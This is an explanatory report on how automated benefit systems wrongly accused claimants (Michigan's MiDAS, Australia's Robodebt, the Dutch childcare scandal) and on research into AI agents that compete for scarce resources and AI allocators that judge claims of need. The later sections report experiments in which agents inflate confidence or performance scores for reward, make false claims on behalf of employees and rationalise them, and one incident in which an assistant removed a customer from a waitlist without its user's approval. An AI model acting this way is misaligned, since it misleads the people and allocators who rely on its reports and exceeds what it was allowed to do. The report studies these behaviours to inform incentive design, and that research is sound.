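From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS decided whether people in Michigan had cheated on unemployment benefits. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. When wages reported by employers did not match a person's claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS treated this as proof of deliberate deception. It treated some multiple-choice answers the same way, even if the claimant also said that any mistake was unintentional. Claimants then had 30 days to appeal before the state demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If they did not pay, the state took their tax refunds and part of their wages.

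MiDAS searched six years of old claims and sent some questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used, so many people never saw the questions. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had stopped claiming in 2013, did not answer a questionnaire posted to her account in 2014. A year later the state charged her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits, an ordinary reason for silence that has nothing to do with fraud.

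The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 the computer had passed to an investigator, according to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Higher error rates that people often quote come from narrower groups of cases. The 93% in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), for example, comes from an early, partial review.

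In most of the reversed cases that make up the 85%, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. The state's main failure was to treat errors as fraud, which could turn a $1,000 debt into a $5,000 one.

Bad data caused other false findings. The agency sometimes spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter, so someone who worked for six weeks, lost her job and then claimed benefits appeared to have worked the whole quarter. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of one batch of reversals to this practice, which the US Department of Labor had disallowed. A few of those people may have worked while claiming, because the agency reversed these findings whenever an employer did not supply weekly figures.

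Michigan refunded more than $20.8 million and later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies found by a computer. It also paid $20 million to settle a lawsuit that about 3,200 people had joined, according to Bridge Michigan.

### Australia: averaged income and a reversed burden of proof

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used the same kind of averaging on a much larger scale. The Australian government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits.

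Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no earnings in those 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the whole year makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in each of them, so she appears to owe money. The method is accurate only for people with steady earnings. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it is especially likely to be wrong for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

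Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand, according to the official inquiry's findings, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Under Robodebt, the government left recipients to disprove the debts it claimed they owed. Some debts went back to 2010-11, so people had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. The government could also add a 10% penalty, according to Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

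The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of these debts from 381,000 people. The government later refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about A$112 million in a first settlement. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, more than the scheme tried to collect.

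### The Netherlands: small errors, total repayment

The Dutch childcare benefit paid parents in advance for most of their childcare costs and left them to pay the rest. If parents could not show that they had paid their full share, the tax office often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A family that received €9,000 and paid only €500 of its €1,000 share could owe the full €9,000. A missing signature could have the same effect.

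The tax office also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the childminding agency they used. If it decided a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, it refused the usual payment plan, so families had to repay very large sums at once. Its software for choosing which applications to check used nationality as a sign of risk. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

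The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the tax office's all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the next month and promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent, and tens of thousands have since qualified.

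Better data would have spared most of Robodebt's victims, but it would not have helped a Dutch family that had paid €500 too little, because the error was real and the harm came from the size of the response.

### Eligible people who cannot prove it

Far more people have to prove their identity or circumstances than face accusations. By late 2022, at least 27 American state agencies required applicants for unemployment benefits to prove who they were, according to NELP, a workers' rights advocacy group. Of these, 22 used an uploaded document and a video selfie, while only nine accepted documents by post, by fax or in person. Some agencies asked questions drawn from credit records, which people with little credit history may be unable to answer. One worker's birth certificate was rejected because it had "too many folds to be ..."

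These accounts show how a check can fail an eligible person, but not how often this happens. Figures on who received help are also hard to interpret. GAO found that 22% of Black applicants for pandemic unemployment assistance in Wisconsin received it, compared with 43% of White applicants. North Dakota had a similar gap, but in New York the two rates were almost equal. GAO did not establish whether the gaps came from how states reviewed claims or from identity thieves who entered certain demographic details more often.

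Britain measures part of the benefits that eligible people miss. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that existing claimants could have received another £3.7 billion in 2025-26, or 1.2% of spending, if they had reported their circumstances accurately. That is a little over a third of what the department overpaid. For Disability Living Allowance, which goes mainly to disabled children and older people, claimants missed out on an amount equal to 8.5% of spending, while the department overpaid 0.9%. One claim in five was too low, always because the person needed more help than the department knew.

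More than half of the money missed on Universal Credit involved housing costs or other benefits that the same department pays. The department could presumably fix some of this by using its own records better, without asking claimants for anything.

The £3.7 billion does not measure the harm done by checks, since people fail to report changes for many reasons. It also leaves out everyone who never claimed, including anyone put off by the paperwork. The department used to call these sums underpayments. It reclassified them because, in law, people are not eligible for more money until they report the facts that would entitle them to it, even though their need exists whether or not they report it.

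### How much checking is worthwhile?

Supporters of stricter checks point first to the public money at risk. The National Audit Office qualified its opinion on the British department's accounts because of fraud and error in £311.2 billion of benefit spending. When a budget is fixed, a false claim can also take help from someone who needs it. Voters who think cheating is easy may stop supporting the programme. An agency can also become too trusting. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the agency that ran MiDAS later paid out up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims during the pandemic.

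Critics reply that an agency can absorb a loss more easily than a family can go without money for rent or food. An accusation also does harm that a refund cannot undo. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Robodebt inquiry, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

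Much of this dispute is about how bad one error is compared with the other. Let paying a false claim cost 1 unit and refusing a true one cost h units. If a claim has a probability q of being false, refusing it does less harm than paying it only when

q > h / (1 + h).

In the example at the start, a flagged claim has a 36% chance of being false. The agency should therefore refuse flagged claims outright only if turning away an honest person is less than 0.56 times as bad as paying a dishonest one (h < 0.56). Few people on either side would accept that weighting for food or rent.

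Investigating the flagged claims is usually better. Suppose an investigation costs 0.1 units and always reveals the truth if the claimant replies. The table gives the total cost of each policy for all 10,000 claims.

| Policy | h = 0.25 | h = 1 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every claim | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Refuse every flagged claim | 151 | 515 | 2,455 |
| Investigate flagged claims, everyone replies | 106 | 106 | 106 |
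| Investigate flagged claims, one honest person in ten does not reply and gets nothing | 118 | 154 | 348 |

The last row shows why Michigan's treatment of people who did not reply mattered so much. If a tenth of honest people miss the letter, investigating is worse than paying everyone when h is above about 4. The agency could avoid most of that harm by phoning people who do not reply, which would cost much less than wrongly refusing them.

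The table makes paying every claim look better than it is, because it assumes the number of false claims stays at 300. If people learned that nobody was checking, more of them would probably lie, and organised thieves certainly would. That is a strong reason to check some claims, but it does not make a flag more reliable as proof.

### What appeals, human review and early payment change

Appeals can correct wrong decisions, but only for people who file them. In Michigan, appeals had resolved only 4,955 fraud findings, about 7% of the total, before the state reviewed the other 62,784. If the 485 honest people in the example appealed at that rate and every appeal succeeded, about 450 would still go without help.

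Appeals also take time and staff. Michigan's backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Waiting does more harm if the agency collects the money in the meantime. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how Grant Bauserman protested on time against a demand for $19,910. The agency took his tax refund six months later, then decided after another three months that he had been eligible all along. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that staff not recover a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly says otherwise. Under that rule, though, some people who do owe money will dispute the debt just to delay paying.

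A successful appeal does little for anyone else if the agency doesn't change its practice. Australian tribunals rejected income averaging in many cases while Robodebt was running, but the government kept using it. The Royal Commission recommended that officials pass important rulings to senior staff and that the new review body publish them.

Human review helps only if the reviewer can get information the computer did not have and is free to disagree with the computer's decision. Michigan's staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they applied the same rules as MiDAS. A consulting firm had proposed that an examiner review each decision the system recommended, but examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree, which would have given busy examiners a reason to agree. When staff later re-examined cases properly, 15% of the reversals in one batch came from new information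 they got by contacting the claimant. Another 7.5% came from information that had reached the agency after its original decision.

Paying before the final check spares honest people the wait, but it can leave them with a debt. The Dutch parents got their money early and were ruined when the tax office asked for it back. Early payment is safer for claimants if the agency reclaims only the amount it overpaid and forgives some honest mistakes. Forgiving debts can be expensive; Michigan waived more than $555 million in pandemic overpayments, an average of about $7,300 per waiver, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023).

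When a benefit is paid monthly, an agency may lose little by continuing to pay flagged claimants until it has checked their claims. Suppose each claim in the example lasts a year and checking takes one month. Paying all 755 flagged claimants during that month loses at most 22.5 units to false claims, even if the agency recovers none of the money. This is worthwhile if a month without money harms an honest claimant by more than about 0.05 units, a twentieth of the cost of paying a false claim for a year. With a one-off grant, the first payment is the whole award, so the same policy would lose all 270 units.

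## Do AI agents overstate their claims when it pays?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision. Agents may have to compete for computing time, a place on a waiting list or a person's attention. In experiments, many agents overstate their claims when that brings a reward, but how often they do so varies widely between models and situations.

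### Confidence reports that win attention

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents that found documents for the same web search. Two ran on the model Qwen3-8B, two on the smaller Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent rated from 0 to 1 how likely its documents were to be relevant, and the system used the documents of the two agents with the highest ratings.

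These reports are about relevance, not need. Someone can check later whether a document was relevant, and nobody goes hungry if an agent's documents go unused. But the incentive resembles the one in the hospital bed example, because an agent can win a scarce place by reporting higher relevance.

The researchers kept each agent's documents and initial confidence fixed, then asked the same model to report its confidence again under different payoffs, including one with no reward. When agents were rewarded simply for being selected, their reported confidence was 0.218 higher on average than with no reward. Among agents whose initial confidence was below the selection cutoff, 95.8% reported enough confidence to cross it when selection was rewarded, and none did without a reward. The researchers stated the payoffs openly, so the experiment shows that these models respond to a reward for exaggerating,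 but it does not show that they would look for such a reward themselves.

### Why rewarding accuracy is not enough

An obvious remedy is to pay agents for accurate reports. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which an agent expects to earn the most by reporting what it really believes. Zhou and colleagues use a version of the Brier score,

1 − (r − y)²,

where r is the report and y is 1 if the documents prove relevant and 0 if they do not. An agent that believes the chance is 0.6 expects to score 0.76 if it reports 0.6 and 0.75 if it reports 0.7. In general, overstating by d lowers the expected score by d², so small exaggerations cost very little.

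Crossing the cutoff, however, brings the whole benefit of selection at once. If that benefit is b and the accuracy score has weight w, an overstatement of d that wins selection pays whenever

b > w × d².

With a weight of 1 and a benefit of 0.04, an agent gains from any overstatement below 0.2 that gets it selected. Raising the weight to 4 lowers this limit to 0.1, but any weight, however large, still leaves an agent just below the cutoff with an incentive to overstate.

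In the experiment, adding an accuracy score reduced the average rise in reports from 0.218 to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. Selection was worth 1 unit and the score had a weight of 1, so by the formula, every overstatement that won a place would have left the agent better off. Nearly half of the eligible agents passed up this likely gain. They may not have calculated it, because 75.3% crossed in a separate test with a tool that calculated the expected earnings from each possible report.

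### Repairing the payments

Zhou and colleagues propose a payment rule called audited pivot scoring. It first subtracts the benefit of being selected from each selected agent's payment, so that agents gain nothing from selection itself.

As in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms described earlier, the rule then charges a selected agent for the value that other agents lose because of its selection, calculated from their reports. It also credits the agent if its own documents prove relevant. Suppose there is one place, worth 1 unit if the documents are relevant. An agent believes its documents have a 0.5 chance of being relevant, and its rival reports 0.6. If the agent wins by reporting 0.7, it expects a credit of 0.5 and a charge of 0.6, so it loses 0.1. If it really believed the chance was 0.7, it would expect to gain 0.1. It therefore does best when the place goes to whichever agent is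 more likely to have relevant documents.

The system has to find out whether documents were relevant before it can give the credit, but it can audit a random sample of agents. If each agent has a 30% chance of being audited, the system divides the credit from each audit by 0.3, so the average credit is the same as if it audited everyone. Larger penalties make rare audits a sufficient deterrent in a similar way. The system also audits agents it did not select, and nothing an agent reports can change its chance of being audited.

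The last part of the rule is the accuracy score, which also depends on the audits. Without it, the agent in the example would do equally well by reporting 0.1 or 0.5, because it would lose the place either way. With a weight of 1, the score adds a loss of 0.04 to the 0.1 that the agent already loses by reporting 0.7. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with the score included, an honest report does better on average than any other, whatever the other agents report.

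They tested the payments on the same models, which could see the expected earnings from each report but chose the report themselves.

| Payment rule | Average distance from initial belief | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Searches with the same selection as honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Accuracy score with the selection benefit cancelled | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
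| Full rule | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Most of the improvement came from cancelling the benefit, and the simpler rule reproduced the honest selection more often than the full rule. The charge and credit help mainly when agents misjudge their payoffs, because they increase an agent's loss from a mistake that changes the selection. When the researchers added random errors to simulated agents' calculations, the full rule reduced wrong selections from 18.6% to 11.2%. They did not test either repair on models without the calculating tool.

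In another simulation, six specialist agents diagnosed 50 database faults, and the system forwarded the findings of two. The success rate was 91% with the full rule, compared with 63% with the accuracy score alone. A program chose the most profitable reports, so the simulation tested the payments, not the models' honesty.

### Benefits the allocator cannot see

The repair works only if the system knows how much the agent benefits from being selected. Suppose selection brings a hidden benefit of 0.04, and the agent has to overstate by 0.03 to overtake its rival. It loses about 0.03 to the charge and another 0.0009 through the accuracy score, so it still gains overall. The full rule greatly narrows the range of overstatements that benefit the agent, since those above about 0.04 no longer do, but it cannot eliminate that range. In simulations, misjudging the benefit by 5% reduced the share of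 searches with the right selection from 100% to 46.5%, and to about 15% with the simpler rule.

Hidden benefits would be normal for an agent that asks for help on someone's behalf. Its user gets a hospital bed or rent money, and the allocator could cancel that benefit only by taking the help away.

Rare audits also make payments erratic. At an audit rate of 10%, the variance of payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full auditing, and the system audited nobody in about half of the rounds. The proof assumes that agents consider only their average earnings in the current round, and does not cover agents that coordinate their reports.

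### Competing for work and money

Agents that are paid for each task have a reason to overstate their abilities. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studied a user who can do a task herself or pay an agent that may fail. A language model that was told its true chance of success on each task still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 without fees and by 0.192 with them. Its reports also became less useful with fees, because the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers fell by half.

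The user could remember failures and refuse to hire the agent again, but this did not make the agent honest. Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium in a two-round game. If the user believes the agent is honest, she blames a failure on bad luck, so the agent can bluff without harming its reputation. If she expects bluffing, failures do harm its reputation, which can limit the bluffing but does not end it.

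The model bluffed less than the theory predicted. Where the theory predicted bluffing on every hard task, the model bluffed about 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would hire it. Even so, a user who trusted its reports would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. Being more suspicious would not help her much, because 71% of that loss comes from information the reports no longer contain.

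In a short, informal experiment, a researcher tested whether models exaggerate more to protect a budget than to increase one. GPT-5 played an analyst for a firm's domestic team, which had a $3 million budget and competed with an international team. The model's instructions gave it the long-term goal of putting US interests first. It had data showing that the team's performance score was 71.3%, and it could infer that reporting at least 90% would prevent a cut or secure an increase.

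| Amount at stake | Inflated the score to avoid a cut | Inflated the score to win an increase |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 28% | 2% |
| $2 million | 44% | 14% |
| $3 million | 64% | 20% |

The model never inflated the score when the budget would stay the same or when nothing suggested that the score would affect the decision. When inflating the score meant a budget of $4 million instead of $3 million, the model did so in 26% of responses if the team's current budget was $4 million, but in only 2% if it was $3 million. If this holds more widely, allocators should expect agents to exaggerate more to keep help than to get more.

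This evidence is limited because it comes from one scenario, with 50 responses at each budget level, which another model graded and the researcher only partly checked. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar pattern at higher rates. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did not, but they showed signs of recognising the scenario as a test, so the researcher considered those results inconclusive.

Agents don't always exaggerate when they have an incentive to, and they can overclaim without one. In *EAIR* (2026), agents rated their own ability to review a software contract. An agent with an incentive to overclaim rated itself almost exactly right on average, while one without an incentive overrated itself by 0.148. A round of competitive bidding made the ratings more assertive in 12 of 30 runs, but its effect on whether the right agent got the job was unclear. Some agents may overclaim because they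 misjudge their own ability, like the cluster users who overestimate what their jobs need.

### Do truthful rules produce truthful agents?

An incentive-compatible rule makes honesty the best choice, but a model may still report something other than the truth. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two models in the same auction, where bidding one's true value is best. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid matched its true value in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B's did only once. Llama 3.1 8B's bids were still close enough that the item went to the right bidder every time.

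Models can also exploit a rule that rewards lying. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied agents that ranked the partners they wanted. The Boston mechanism favours those who rank an option first, and agents that misreported their preferences under it often got a better partner. Fewer agents gained by misreporting under another rule, but some still misreported, perhaps because they misunderstood the rule or overthought it.

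Some exaggeration is predictable enough to correct. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gave eight models a stake in making a listener overestimate a number. By default, the models added the size of their stake to the true number. A listener who knows the stake can subtract it to recover the true number. But an allocator of help rarely knows how much each claimant stands to gain.

### When an agent speaks for someone else

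People who want to exaggerate can have an AI agent do it for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a 2025 *Nature* paper from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. In one task, participants saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. The researchers compared people who reported the number themselves with people who had a machine report it.

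| Who reported the roll | Share of people who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine following rules the participant wrote | About 75% |
| A machine trained on data the participant chose | About half |
| A machine set between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

People cheated most often when they never had to state the lie explicitly. Someone who asks an agent to get as much help as it can is in a similar position, because the request does not mention lying and the agent fills in the form.

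The researchers also gave people's written instructions to human agents and to language models. When the instructions asked for outright cheating on the die roll, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and the human agents 42%. In a game about reporting income for tax, the rates were 61% and 26%. The most effective safeguard was a line in the user's prompt explicitly forbidding cheating in that task, but a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add it. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may respond differently.

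Some newer models made false claims without being instructed to be dishonest. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) set up a simulated company in which agents assigned work on behalf of employees. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, each wanted to avoid a project with Bob, who had harassed them, but one of them had to take it. Their agents could read about the harassment in private messages and had instructions not to reveal it. Another agent kept asking them for reasons.

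Of the 135 agents that tried to get the other project, 41 made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for it. Another 66 gave reasons that were true but misleading. Most false claims exaggerated something real, such as past work, and only eight were entirely made up. In 20 of the 41 cases, the agent had acknowledged in its written reasoning that the claim was false, and in 18 of those it then rationalized making the claim. Adding an instruction never to lie made no clear difference, with about 30% of agents making false claims either way.

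These figures come from seven open-weight models. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 4 of 20 cases, though it often misdirected instead, and GPT-5.6 Sol made false claims in 2 of 20. Taraz and colleagues warn that the rates may not apply outside this one scenario.

Alice had a serious reason to avoid Bob, but her agent hid it and gave a weaker, false one instead. An allocator that caught the lie could wrongly conclude that she had no real need. Agents also deceived more often when they had stronger instructions to keep secrets. Without any such instruction, 71% of agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob, and 38% did not deceive anyone. With a strict instruction, only 1% revealed this, and 21% did not deceive anyone.

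An agent can also move its user up a queue without claiming anything. According to Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), an AI assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval and could not undo the removal. Making honest reports more rewarding would not have prevented this, because the assistant changed the queue directly.

### Crowding without lying

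Agents can waste a shared resource even when all their requests are honest. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each to run on either of two simulated servers. One server had failed and recovered, and could now complete six jobs a round, while the other could complete two. When nine jobs and one round remained, the agents saw a record proving that the larger server was working again.

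Four of the five models sent all or nearly all of their requests to the larger server. They left the smaller server idle and finished about six of a possible eight jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished 4.9 jobs on average. If each agent had chosen at random with the best odds, the group would have finished 7.4.

This happened because agents with identical information tended to make the same choice. Giving each agent a different number, without explaining its purpose, raised the average from 6.0 to 7.25 jobs for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 for Gemini. Giving everyone in a group the same number helped Gemini much less and made GPT-6.1 Sol's results worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 sent every request to the larger server either way. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes a related problem, in which agents see the same false pattern in a few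 recent rounds and all request a resource at once.

Agents may also ask for more than the group can sustain because each does better with more. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers five agents that share one server to provide services such as images and video. Each agent improves its own service by requesting more computing power, but the server cuts everyone's allocation if their combined requests exceed a limit.

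Charging for requests can ease this kind of crowding. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several agents that depend on answers from one busy person. Charging agents for the attention each question uses leads them to search more for themselves and ask less when the person's time is scarce. But the number of questions is a poor guide to how well agents use that time. Agents that can keep working while they wait, and withdraw questions they have since answered themselves, may ask more often and still reduce the total burden.

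## How do AI allocators respond to claims of need?

Most tests of language models as allocators give the model true information about every recipient, so they show what the model values but not whether it would believe someone who exaggerated. A few recent studies show which statements influence a model's decision by changing only what the claimant says.

### Tests that supply the facts

In the Social Welfare Function Benchmark, Shi and colleagues had 20 models assign tasks to a group of 12 smaller models, counting each task as a job opportunity. The score multiplies fairness (how evenly the allocator spreads the tasks) by efficiency (how much success it gets for the cost). Among the models, DeepSeek-V3 scored highest with 30.1 and GPT-5 lowest with 18.0. Assigning tasks at random scored 27.6, higher than 15 of the 20 models. A rule that always chose the recipient with the fewest tasks so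 far scored 36.5, higher than every model.

The recipients could not exaggerate, but each started with a public rating of its general ability, and some of the strongest chat models kept relying on these ratings after the recipients' actual results contradicted them. This would be more dangerous if recipients could write their own ratings. In the version published in July 2026, Shi and colleagues conclude that common persuasion strategies easily change how models allocate. However, the persuasion was in the allocator's own instructions, so this finding does not show how models respond to pleas from recipients.

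Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to find the fairest way to divide items among people. The prompts stated how much each person valued each item, so nobody could misreport. In one example, the first person values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. If the first person gets the third item and the second person gets the first item, each gets a value of 35, but the first person would rather swap. If the first person gets the first item and the second person gets the second item, they get values of 45 and 40, and neither wants to swap. People often prefer equal outcomes like the first division, while the models more often produced divisions like the second. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose from a list of divisions, they also preferred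 equal outcomes.

*Don't Try This at Home* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, University of Toronto) compared GPT, Claude and Gemini models with standard algorithms for dividing goods, using invented cases and 4,835 real ones from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide things. The best algorithm beat every model on all three measures of fairness and efficiency, and the models did worse as the cases got larger. Spliddit's users could have misstated how much they valued each good, although each had to divide exactly 1,000 points among the goods, much like the food banks with their budgets of shares. The researchers took the stated values as given.

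*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 150 people who judged whether their share of a pirate treasure was acceptable. Each model agreed with the matching person's answers between 55% and 67% of the time, not far above guessing on a yes-or-no question, though people also disagreed with one another. The models were stricter than people, and much more likely to call a division fair if nobody would prefer someone else's share. The models judged their own shares rather than allocating to others, and the researchers assigned all the values, so there was nothing to misreport.

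Of these tests, the one in *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to a real benefit office. Several models ranked homeless households in St. Louis by priority for housing, using questionnaires the households had answered about themselves. The rankings differed between models, between runs of the same model, and from the official vulnerability scores. The models also predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than those scores did. The households had a reason to overstate their problems, but the researchers did not test whether the answers were true. If an office used a model this inconsistent, a refused household could get a better result just by applying again.

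### The stated cause of a need

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people appealing for help with rent, medical bills or education. Some appeals differed only in the stated cause of the problem. In different versions of one rent appeal, the claimant had lost his job after months of weak sales, had quit in the hope of finding something better, or had been fired for missing shifts because of his drinking. In another version, he had been fired for the same reason but was now in treatment and more than 30 days sober. The models could not check any of these claims.

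An equal split among five claimants would give each $2,000. On average, people whose problems had an outside cause received $469 more than people who had made a poor choice. Those who had made a poor choice received $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Among people with a stigmatised cause, those who said they were doing something about it received $795 more than those who did not. That last figure is the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from $355 to $1,234.

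Lukk was studying bias, but the results also show how much a claimant could gain by lying. A claimant who is still drinking could gain hundreds of dollars by adding a sentence about treatment, while one who admits to drinking loses money to someone who leaves it out. The claimant owes the same rent in every version. Treatment might make the money more likely to do lasting good, but it is hard to say the same of being laid off instead of quitting. The models' preferences match how the public tends to judge welfare claimants, and Lukk warns against treating that as a standard of justice.

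The differences by race and gender were much smaller, at most $121 on average. When appeals differed only in the claimant's name, most models split the money equally, perhaps because they detected a test for bias. They rarely split it equally when only the cause differed. Developers may have trained models to ignore race and gender but not sympathetic stories.

### Pleas and unverified facts

Many offices have written criteria, which leave less room for sympathy. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models stick to such criteria in *The Follow-Up Effect*. They wrote 130 requests for things such as refunds and insurance payments, all of which clearly failed the criteria because one required item was missing. In one case, a customer claimed $750 for a stand mixer and plates broken by a falling cabinet, but the insurer had no proof she had owned them. The model saw the criteria, a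 sheet of verified facts, and a note from the customer labelled unverified.

The researchers changed only the note, which was either neutral or contained an emotional appeal, insults and threats, a made-up fact that filled the gap, or a false claim that a supervisor had already approved the request. Every approval was wrong under the rules. The table gives the approval rate with the neutral note and the change in percentage points with each of the other notes.

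| Model | Neutral note | Emotional appeal | Insults and threats | Made-up fact | False supervisor approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoning off | 14.4% | −0.8 | −1.5 | +19.8 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, reasoning off | 5.6% | −0.8 | −1.0 | +5.7 | −1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reasoning off | 0.5% | +2.6 | +1.0 | +8.9 | −0.5 |
| Seed-2.0-Mini, reasoning off | 5.9% | +0.5 | −1.3 | +22.1 | −2.3 |
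| Seed-2.0-Mini, reasoning on | 9.5% | −0.5 | −4.1 | +28.2 | +32.6 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, reasoning on | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Emotional appeals, pressure and well-made arguments from the verified facts had little effect, with the arguments adding at most 3.1 points. A made-up fact had a much larger effect. Reasoning before answering reduced that effect to 4 points or less for DeepSeek, Luna and Haiku, but not for Seed.

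In the seven settings that Yao and colleagues compared, the models approved requests 14 to 49 percentage points more often when a customer gave a made-up fact in reply to a denial than when the same fact was the only note on a new request. Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning on approved 22.4% of the replies and 3.0% of the new requests. At a 22.4% approval rate, one false reply about the $750 claim would bring in an average of $168. Customers who only asked again politely or made an emotional appeal succeeded less than 2% of the time.

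Even without a denial, when the reviewer had only replied "Noted.", a separate message did better than the same words inside the original request in six of the seven settings, by as much as 43 points. The models may treat a later message as newer than the records. With an added line stating that the records had been rechecked and had not changed, the gap was significant in only one setting. But the line also made the models less likely to believe claims in new requests, so timing cannot be the whole explanation.

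GPT-6.1-Sol approved none of the requests in any test, which suggests that stronger models may resist such claims, but it was the only frontier model tested. The study measures trust in unverified claims rather than the ability to detect lies, because a customer who really had the receipt would have written the same message and the reviewer could not ask to see it. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) studies models that can defer a decision on a benefit claim when important facts are missing. The models differed in how often they wrongly approved or denied incomplete claims instead of deferring.

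Emotion can matter more when there are no criteria to apply. When people debated a language model, emotional appeals changed its response 40% of the time, according to *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025). A debate has no verified fact sheet and often no correct answer, so the two results are compatible. An allocator that makes open-ended judgements about who deserves help is probably easier to sway than one that applies written rules.

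### Medical triage by language models

In triage, the patient's words are often the main evidence, so a model cannot dismiss them just because they are unverified. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models conversations between nurses and patients, 425 simulated and 50 written by clinicians, and had them rate each patient's urgency from 1 to 5 as the conversation went on. In a further test on 50 of the conversations, models and three emergency clinicians could choose when to decide. The best model scored 0.295 and every clinician scored at least 0.887, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the correct ratings.

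The models' ratings depended mostly on the patient's main complaint, which came in the first four turns. Removing those turns changed the results, while removing later ones made almost no difference. When the researchers moved the complaint to the end, the models did as well as before once they reached it, so the complaint itself mattered, not its place in the conversation. The models could pick out warning signs from the rest of the conversation but failed to use them to improve their ratings.

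None of these patients was exaggerating. But if later answers hardly change the rating, a patient who complains of chest pain may keep a high priority even when everything else he says points to heartburn, and someone who mentions a serious symptom only in passing may never get the priority she needs.

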